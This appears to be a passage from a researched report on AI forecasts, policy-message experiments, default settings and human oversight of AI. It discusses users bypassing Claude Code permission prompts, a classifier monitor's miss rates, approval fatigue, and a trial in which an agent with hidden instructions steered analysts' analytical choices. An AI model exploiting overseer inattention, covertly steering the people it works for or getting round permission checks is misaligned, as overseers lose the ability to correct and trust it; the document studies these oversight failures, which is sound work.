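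Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of 1.5-hour tasks and 50 per cent of 8-hour tasks (the second figure is made up). One newspaper reports a horizon of 1.5 hours and another 8 hours. Both are right, but they are reporting different points on a curve, not wording the same claim differently. By contrast, people in the AI Impacts survey gave inconsistent answers about the same point. A true framing experiment with METR's measure would compare "succeeds 80 per cent of the time" with "fails 20 per cent of the time".

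The more useful horizon depends on the job. Someone who can easily check the results and discard failures may care about the 50 per cent horizon, but even an 80 per cent success rate is too low for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

Forecasts about this measure contain two percentages, the forecaster's confidence and the model's success rate, which are easy to mix up. The institute's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take eight hours or more. The median year for the same forecast was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

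Surveys can also use the same abbreviation for different milestones. AI Impacts uses "HLMI" for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, uses it for human-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. Because this is a lower bar, an earlier date for it needn't mean that the researchers surveyed were more optimistic.

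In opinion polls, the choice of cut-off can reverse a result. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans to rate the AI research of either the United States or China. Ten per cent rated the American work the best in the world and 7 per cent said the same of the Chinese work, but when "above average" ratings are added, China leads by 52 per cent to 46.

### Do messages change views on AI policy?

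Zhang and Dafoe also ran one of the early experiments on messages about AI policy. They surveyed 2,000 people through the polling firm YouGov, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where they worked on the project. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the details. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

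- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Afterwards, people said how far they agreed with two policies: investing more in military AI, even if this risked a worse arms race, and cooperating with China, even if this meant losing some American advantages.

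Only the Musk article made much difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. That figure measures how strongly people agreed, not how many changed sides. Its readers were also more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. In the sample as a whole, support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05), and many people backed both. The article may have worked by pointing out a conflict that readers hadn't noticed. If so, they responded to an argument, which makes this emphasis framing rather than the kind of reversal that the disease problem produced.

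There are reasons to doubt this result. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war but had little effect, so the result may depend on the speaker or on details of the text. With three articles and two policies, there were six comparisons. Even if no article had an effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The comparison group also read about an arms race, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the phrase "arms race".

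A different worry is that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with news headlines on 10,800 people, a figure from a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. People still cared about present harms after reading about existential risk, and they consistently prioritised bias, misinformation and job losses over it. Hoes's post called existential risk "sci-fi doom", so any bias on her part would probably have favoured the opposite result, as the blog that quotes her points out.

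A sample of this size could reveal quite small effects, since even two groups of 2,000 people are enough to detect an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations four times out of five. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes individual readers worry less about other problems. Institutions could still be distracted, because a parliament has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Time or money they spend on extinction risk may leave less for other problems, even if voters care about both.

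Campaigners also ask whether warnings about extinction persuade people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't relate extinction to their own lives. After testing messages, they conclude that concern about AI rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that present harms matter more to people. But concern about AI is not the same as support for a particular rule. Someone worried about her job may want retraining more than limits on training advanced models.

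General support for regulation may also already be too high for any message to raise it much. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that an overwhelming majority of Americans already agreed that AI and robots need careful management. People start to disagree when a policy involves a trade-off, as both of Zhang and Dafoe's did, so experiments on specific trade-offs are more informative than questions about regulation in general.

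### Would the effects survive a real debate?

Zhang and Dafoe's participants read at most one article and answered in the same survey, so the results can't show whether they would have felt the same a month later or after hearing the other side. In a public debate, the same person would hear both that the United States must stay ahead and that an arms race could lead to war. The two messages might cancel out, or the one she heard last might have more influence. GovAI suggested testing longer material, such as opinion articles and videos, and cited research by Coppock and colleagues on the long-lasting effects of newspaper opinion pieces. Those pieces weren't about AI, so the research supports running such a test but can't predict its result.

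People's starting point has also changed since 2019. The Los Angeles Times noted in September 2026 that the argument over AI and extinction had reached many people outside the field. People who join an experiment now, including those in the comparison group who read no article, have probably heard the main warnings already. A new trial might therefore find a smaller effect even if the message had worked the first time people heard it. To measure whether a message's effect lasts, experimenters would need to show some people both sides and question everyone again several weeks later about a policy with a stated cost.

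## When do default settings shape how AI is used?

Designers and lawmakers like defaults because they can work on people who never consider the question, whereas a campaign message works only if somebody reads it and changes her mind. The size of the effect varied widely between the pooled studies, and it also varies widely between AI products. A user sees no harm from a setting that lets a company train on her chats, so she has little reason to change it. But a rule that a programming agent must ask permission before it acts interrupts her all day, and by June 2026 many users had found ways around it.

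### Why people stay with a default

Psychologists usually give three explanations for why people stick with defaults. A default saves effort, because keeping it takes no action. It can look like a recommendation from whoever set it. And it can become the reference point, so that people see any change as giving something up.

Each explanation also suggests where a default will be weak. When the default itself creates work, people may save effort by changing it. A default taken as a recommendation should carry little weight with people who distrust its source or know the subject better. A default that serves as a reference point should matter less to someone who already has a different habit, such as a programmer used to running commands without asking anyone.

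To measure a default's effect, researchers have to compare similar people who started with different defaults. The share of people who keep a default doesn't measure its effect. If 90 per cent keep a setting, perhaps 85 per cent would have chosen it anyway, and some of the others may have sensibly decided that changing it wasn't worth an hour of paperwork.

### Organ donation and the final outcome

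In the most famous comparison, *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 per cent who stayed donors when the default was to donate. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79 per cent agreed. So most of the effect came from willing people not signing up when the default was not to donate.

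The difference in consent rates between countries looked even larger. About 12 per cent of Germans had consented to organ donation under an opt-in system, while Austria presumed consent and counted more than 99 per cent of its people as donors. But Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent was associated with only about 16 per cent more actual donors. Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in deceased donation between opt-in and presumed-consent systems.

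Before a registration can lead to a transplant, the person must die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, and hospital staff must recognise a possible donor. In many countries, doctors also still ask the family, who learn little about the person's wishes from the fact that he never filled in a form. Presumed consent changes the register at once, but hospitals still need trained transplant coordinators, and families may still need persuading.

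Anyone who sets a default for an AI system needs to measure its effect as well as how often it is used. For example, a company can count how many sessions start with human approval switched on, but the important measure is how many dangerous actions people stop.

### Why developers abandoned manual approval

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026 it normally started in manual mode, in which it asks the user before most such actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

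Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how users had responded by June:

- 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 62 per cent of users had used bypass mode, which skips nearly all the checks, or had clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
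- 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These figures overlap, so they can't be added together, and they don't all mean that a user had given up control. A rule that lets Claude run a code formatter is fairly harmless, but many of the rules were much broader. Anthropic counted 5 per cent that allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. The 62 per cent includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once. The 25 per cent is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the default, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its customers evaded its own safety feature.

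Effort explains most of this. A pension saver who does nothing stays in the plan, but in manual mode the work stops if the user does nothing, because Claude waits for an answer. The default therefore required an active choice from users dozens or hundreds of times a day, by Anthropic's account. Suppose each prompt takes three seconds and there are 100 a day (both numbers are made up). Keeping the default then takes five minutes a day, plus the interruptions, while leaving it takes one click. Claude Code offered that click inside the prompt, when the user was most likely to be annoyed.

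Any implied recommendation was also mixed. The company endorsed manual mode as the safe choice and put the word "dangerously" in the name of the command for skipping permissions. But a prompt that includes "don't ask again" suggests that not being asked is normal. Programmers may also trust their own judgement about commands on their own machines.

Users' experience pushed them the same way, since they notice every wasted minute but seldom see a harmful command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they must approve many similar requests. It also notes that many users had set up blanket rules for convenience. Gusto, a company that adopted the automated alternative, said the same fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

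The manual default may still have had some effect. Three-quarters of interactive sessions started in some mode other than bypass, and more people might have used bypass mode if every session had begun there. But the default was failing as a safeguard, much as presumed consent does, because many users who kept the setting were approving almost everything.

### How automated review became the default

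In Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, a second AI model (the classifier) reviews Claude's riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode began as an opt-in research preview, which Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists among that week's new features. It became the default in stages. The stages in the table come from Anthropic's August announcement and its Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

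| Date in 2026 | Sessions that start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise |
|---|---|
| 14 August | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions through outside cloud providers, or with usage reporting switched off |
| 28 September | Interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, on every plan and provider |
| 29 September | Some automated runs with no person present |
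| 16 October | Anthropic returns many of those automated runs to manual mode |

In August, auto mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise customers, programmers who pay for direct access to the models, and customers of cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic said it wanted to give administrators time to review the change. The exemption for these customers lasted about six weeks. On 22 October, the company said that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default. In early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on recent versions.

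People who had already made a choice mostly kept it. According to a September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, subscribers who had set another starting mode were asked once whether to switch, and their setting stayed the same if they declined. An organisation's administrator can set a default starting mode, which employees can still change, or can remove a choice altogether by disabling auto mode for everyone. Manual mode is no longer the default, but its value in the settings file is still "default".

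The new default should last longer than the old one, because keeping it now takes less effort than changing it, and a user who does nothing gets fewer interruptions. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computation when it announced the change, so any rise in use since August reflects the lower price as well as the new default.

To judge whether the change made people safer, Anthropic relied partly on an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught. It also re-examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those under manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional then. The people and companies that chose it may have been more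 careful, or may have used it for different work, so the gap doesn't show what happens when everyone else starts in auto mode too. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on business plans completed about 25 per cent more code changes.

The switch could leave careful users worse off. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the classifier let 17 per cent through. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic considered the 17 per cent rate a large improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving every action carefully. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. Careful users can return to manual mode with a keystroke if they notice that the default has changed, and Claude Code shows a notice the first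 time. A default has to suit the people who won't choose for themselves, and the June figures suggest that few of them were reading the prompts closely.

### Who has to act before a company trains on data?

Users hardly notice defaults about training data, unlike permission prompts. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train models on people's chats and coding sessions if they allowed it. Existing users saw a notice with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, already set to on. Anyone who accepted without changing the switch agreed to the training and to storage for up to five years instead of 30 days. OpenAI also trains on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns the setting off. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default.

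The effort of opting out wouldn't by itself keep many people sharing their chats, since moving a switch takes a second. But nothing reminds them later that the switch is on. A programmer in manual mode was inconvenienced by the default at every prompt, while someone who shares her chats never sees what happens to them. Turning the switch off later also can't remove her data from a model the company has already trained. Users might discount the recommendation implied by the default, because the company plainly benefits, but only if they read the notice closely enough to realise they have a choice.

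A company could measure the effect of the default by randomly setting the switch to on for some new users and off for others. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how many users consented because of the default. When Anthropic analysed the flagged coding sessions, it used only accounts that had "opted in" to data use. Some of those people presumably made a deliberate decision, and others just accepted the new terms.

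The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as valid consent under European privacy law. But companies don't always need consent. They can argue that they have a legitimate interest in using the data, and then people have a right to object. Meta took that route in 2025 when it began training AI on public posts by adults in the EU. A company can therefore still make data use the default, but it needs a legal basis other than consent.

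The same question arises between businesses in copyright. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a company may copy works in order to analyse them if it has lawful access and the owner has not reserved the rights. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. The British government proposed a similar opt-out system in December 2024, and musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

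Supporters of an opt-out say that it keeps works available for training while letting owners refuse. But refusing can take real work for an individual photographer. She has to learn that the right exists, find a signal that the companies' software recognises, and deal with copies of her pictures on websites she doesn't control. If she never opts out, she may be willing, unaware or too busy, and the law allows her pictures to be used for training in all three cases.

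*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) examined how often website owners restrict automated data collection. In a single year, restrictions came to cover about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a large collection used for training, but at least 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. This fits the effort explanation, since sites with staff and something to sell opted out far more often than the rest of the web. Owners who didn't opt out may still have objected to the collection.

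### Laws that assume people stay put

Some laws assume that users in general tend to keep default settings. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. *Behavioural economics in EU competition law* (Stones, 2025) traces several of these duties to status quo bias. Gatekeepers must make it easy to uninstall apps and change defaults. For certain services, including search engines, browsers and virtual assistants, they must show people a choice screen instead of selecting their own service without asking. They may not design menus that undermine these choices.

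The idea came from earlier competition cases. Microsoft had shipped Windows with its own media player and browser, and Google had made phone manufacturers install its search app and its browser, Chrome. Neither company prevented people from downloading a rival product. Preinstallation could still harm rivals because, as the European Commission found, many users stayed with whatever was already there, even when something better was available.

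In those cases, the Commission had to show evidence that users behaved this way in the market concerned. It generally doesn't need that evidence under the Digital Markets Act, because the duties apply whether or not anyone has demonstrated the bias. Stones accepts that assuming the bias is a "major distortion" of behavioural economics, whose findings depend on context. Some people aren't biased, some learn from experience, and two biases can pull the same person in opposite directions. A fixed assumption will therefore sometimes lead the law to forbid harmless conduct.

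He still defends it because firms need to know in advance what is legal and because case-by-case inquiry is slow and expensive for everybody. He would even extend the approach to ordinary competition cases, as long as research and past enforcement support each assumption.

His argument is persuasive where a mistake would do little harm. A choice screen wastes a few seconds if users have no status quo bias, and could open a market if they do. The organ donation experiment suggests that people who have to choose can answer quite differently from people with an unfavourable default. The argument is weaker for a rule that relies on a default to keep people safe. If a law had required programming agents to start in manual mode, on the assumption that users would stay there, Anthropic would have complied in full while users switched off the prompts or approved them without reading. Before lawmakers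 assume that a default will hold, they should at least ask whether keeping it inconveniences users every day.

### Do defaults hold for firms with lawyers?

Most of the evidence on defaults concerns individuals making small decisions. A firm with millions at stake has good reason to read the terms and pay someone to change them. For example, Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Both companies negotiated over the default because they expected hundreds of millions of phone owners to keep it.

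A legal default can still matter to firms like these because it determines who has to pay whom. If AI companies may train on a newspaper's archive unless the publisher objects, a large publisher will object and then offer a licence. If the companies need permission first, they will ask for a licence. The two rules could lead to similar contracts for a publisher with lawyers but very different results for the photographer.

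Expertise doesn't make people immune to status quo bias. In *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules* (1998), Korobkin asked law students to advise imaginary clients on contracts. They valued a term more highly when it was already the legal default. The students had no money at stake and little experience, so this is weak evidence about a company's legal department. Stones notes that people are more likely to overcome a bias when they face the same decision repeatedly, in stable conditions and with quick, accurate feedback. A firm signing its first contract for AI agents has almost none of these advantages, unlike one that buys cloud computing every month.

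Firms also set defaults for their employees. When Anthropic moved its subscribers to auto mode in August, it gave corporate administrators extra time to decide, though some had already decided. Garner Health, for example, had used its central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An administrator with time and technical knowledge can evaluate such a change, but employees, like individual customers, find the mode already on when they start work.

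## Do people who supervise AI trust it too much?

People who supervise AI often trust it too much, especially when the system is nearly always right and checking it takes effort. Students, airline pilots and professional data analysts have all followed automated advice they could have questioned. But people also override good advice from machines, so telling every overseer to trust AI less would make some of them worse at the job.

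Many AI rules rely on human oversight, meaning that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. An overseer who approves everything adds delay without making the system safer.

### What students and pilots missed

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, when computers were taking over more of the work in aircraft cockpits. They described it as using the machine's signals as a shortcut instead of looking for information oneself. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system although other information contradicts it.

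*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with student volunteers in a simulated flight task. Some students had only gauges, which were always right, while others also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their training and the gauges contradicted it.

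*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that professional pilots in a simulator overlooked failures the automation had not flagged and shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. An investigator who relies on the memory of someone supervising an AI may therefore hear about checks that nobody made.

People who supervise coding agents can make both kinds of error. A user who approves a dangerous command when Claude Code asks permission makes an error of commission. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the commands, and the user no longer sees most of them. Her errors will then mostly be omissions, which are harder to notice because there is no prompt to show that she had a chance to object.

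In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and explained both complacency and bias mainly by attention. People with several tasks attend to the ones that the machine isn't handling. Experts were affected as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably solved the problem. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They detected about a third of its failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they had little difficulty detecting failures.

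A more dependable system tends to get less attention, but the system and its overseer together may still be safer. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions and its overseer catches 80 of them, while a better system makes 10 errors and its less attentive overseer catches only 3. The second overseer shows far more automation bias, yet 7 errors get through instead of 20. To judge oversight, a regulator needs to know how many errors remain after the person has checked the system's work.

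### When people ignore good advice

Other experiments found too little trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a human. People who had seen the model's forecasts and their results were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made a similar mistake.

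In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate.

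The two results are reasonably consistent, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost trust after seeing the model make mistakes, while most participants in the other experiments had not seen the algorithm fail. An overseer's trust in an AI agent may therefore depend on which of its failures she sees, and clumsy code is much easier to notice than a harmful command.

Radiologists have shown the same reluctance. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI system read X-rays more accurately than two-thirds of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they often overrode its high-confidence predictions. They didn't know when to rely on the system rather than themselves.

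It is harder to learn when to trust general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the technology's abilities "jagged", because leading systems succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. An overseer who checks only the parts that a human would find hard may miss errors in the easier parts.

The broadest evidence on how people and AI perform together is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 in g, an effect size similar to d, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person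 tended to worsen the results when the AI was more accurate. Combinations lost accuracy on decisions and did better at creating content.

This seems to count against human oversight, since AI is now more accurate than its human partner at a growing number of tasks. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before agents that run commands for hours were common. The meta-analysis also compares overall performance, and an overseer who stops one disaster in 10,000 actions could be worth having even if she slightly lowers the quality of the other 9,999. Overall performance also can't be used to tell whether people trusted the AI too much or too little, because both mistakes reduce it.

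### When reporting an error creates work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review a set of AI suggestions in an annotation task, which involves labelling or checking data. They randomly varied how good the first three suggestions were, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accurate work earned extra money.

When people had to correct the AI's errors themselves, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. This requirement added work only for those who reported an error, and it didn't change the AI's quality or how trustworthy it looked. At least part of what looks like excessive trust must therefore be a wish to avoid work.

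Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so any false alarms they raised did not outweigh the errors they caught. That doesn't prove that making people sceptical would help, because nobody can assign attitudes at random and sceptics may simply be more careful workers. Sceptics might also waste time on correct suggestions if the AI system were much better.

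Missed errors in this task harmed nobody, and people who review AI output for a living may develop habits that a single session could not show. The finding about effort is still useful to anyone who designs a review form, because a workplace can easily reproduce the difference between asking reviewers to flag an error and asking them to flag and fix it, often by accident.

### One dangerous command among dozens

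Anthropic's August 2026 test of permission prompts came closer to how people oversee a working agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

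Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the comparison convincing and wrote that "Confirmation fatigue is real", but added that the classifier would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

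The test gives little support for keeping the human as a second check for that 11 per cent. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, about 5 per cent. If people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, the testers should have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

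Anthropic used these figures to argue for its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, and someone whose own files are at stake might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care than normal, and these commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. Programmers rejected 3 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused safe commands at about that rate, their 13.6 per cent shows that some of them recognised the danger.

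Approval fatigue would explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but so would learning from experience, since each safe prompt is evidence that the next one will be safe. By Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for such cases, someone who starts with no idea of the risk should put the chance that the next command is dangerous at 1 in 12 after 10 safe ones and 1 in 52 after 50. She would have reason to pay less attention even if she weren't tired. Experimenters could tell the two explanations apart by giving people a break halfway through, because rest should relieve fatigue but wouldn't change what they had learned. They would also need to place the dangerous command at random, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did.

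### Rare things are easy to miss

Research on visual search, where people look for an object in a cluttered picture, supports the idea that rarity itself causes errors. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In this low-prevalence effect, people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

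Even experts can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), radiologists missed 12 per cent of the cancers in a set of breast X-rays when half the cases had cancer, and 30 per cent when the researchers mixed the same X-rays into normal screening work, where cancer is rare.

Dangerous commands are also rare, so overseers will probably miss more of them than a test with many dangerous examples would suggest. The size of the effect may differ, though, because a command is in plain view in the prompt and the user has to understand it rather than find it. Anthropic's testers also missed 86 per cent, far more than the radiologists did, so rarity is probably only part of the explanation.

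The same people can be much more critical when the task changes. Claude Code users rejected only 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic thinks this is because people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, since plans come up less often, are written in ordinary language and determine the next hour of work. But users may also reject a plan just because they want something different, and most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. So a high approval rate can't show that people have stopped reading, and the experiment with planted commands is much better evidence that they have.

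### When is a check worth the time?

If most commands are safe and each check takes time, it may be sensible to skip some of them. Checking pays only if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is dangerous, L is the loss that the check would prevent and c is the cost of checking. For simplicity, assume at first that a careful check always works.

Take a developer whose time is worth £60 an hour and who needs 20 seconds to read a command properly. A check costs about 33p. Let one command in 10,000 be dangerous. The answer then depends on the size of the loss and on who bears it. (All these figures are invented.)

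| Whose loss counts | Loss from one dangerous command | Expected loss per prompt | Is a 33p check worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist with a recent backup | £100 | 1p | No |
| An employee, counting only her own trouble | £1,000 | 10p | No |
| Her employer | £100,000 | £10 | Yes |
| The employer and its customers | £1,000,000 | £100 | Yes |

The break-even loss is about £3,300. The hobbyist can reasonably skip the checks because nobody else suffers if she is wrong. Skipping them also serves the employee's own interests, but it harms her employer and its customers. She may fully understand the risk and have no cognitive bias. Her employer has an incentive problem, which training on automation bias wouldn't solve.

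*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) similarly argues that it is "both socially and cognitively rational" for public officials to rely on AI when time is short and managers set productivity targets. An official who questions an output loses time immediately, while the benefit is uncertain and may go to a citizen she never meets.

Whether a human check is worth its cost also depends on how much it catches. Suppose a classifier already blocks 89 per cent of dangerous commands, so that the employer's expected loss falls from £10 to £1.10 per prompt. If people catch only 5 per cent of what remains, as Anthropic's testers did, a check that costs 33p prevents an expected loss of about 6p. If a careful reviewer could catch half, the check would prevent an expected loss of 55p and would be worth making. So it can make sense to drop routine approvals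 while paying for proper review of the few actions that could do great damage.

All this assumes that the overseer knows p, which she can't learn from her own experience. If she has approved 1,000 commands without an accident, she can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a danger rate above about 3 in 1,000. If an accident would cost £100,000, checking is worthwhile unless the rate is below 1 in 300,000. To show that it was, she would need about 900,000 safe commands in a row, and she would have to be sure of hearing about every accident. A company that collects records from all its users could estimate the rate, but an individual who decides from her own good record that checking is pointless is drawing far too strong a conclusion, and it does seem fair to call that "bias".

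Money should also change people's behaviour a good deal if they are simply weighing costs and benefits, but research by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro suggests that it may not. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, the researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Those who saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions said "I don't know" much less often. They were about a third as accurate as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones only slightly reduced the effect.

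That result is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort, because saying "I don't know" takes no effort either. The participants may have had good reason to expect the suggestions to be right, since AI systems outside the laboratory usually give better advice. But their growing confidence is a problem for oversight, because people who feel sure see no need to look further.

Reliance can also grow with use. Spatola reports that in his own research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system then gave wrong guidance, they had trouble detecting even obvious errors. An agency that tests its staff in the first week might therefore overestimate how many mistakes they will catch a year later.

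### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In the experiments so far, the researchers could say which answers were wrong, but experts often face decisions with several reasonable answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret it.

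Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to judge whether an advice programme made farms more productive, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

Each analyst made four choices, each between two defensible options: how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make the best honest case for that option. It was not allowed to distort the data, and it had to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

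The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, when chance would have given 50, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it than if their agent favoured the alternative. The pattern held for all four choices. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, gives the rates as 92 per cent for the measure of productivity, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the method of comparison and 81 for the coverage.

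The agent's arguments, or its mere insistence, changed the minds of some analysts who already had at least a tentative preference. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, analysts who had already expressed a preference switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. The main statistical model put the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and TecnoAndroid notes that the test was one-sided, which is more lenient. By then the analysts had a numerical estimate and a stated target to compare it with, which left less room for persuasion. But the estimate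 depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme from the agents' assigned preferences alone, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common recommendation.

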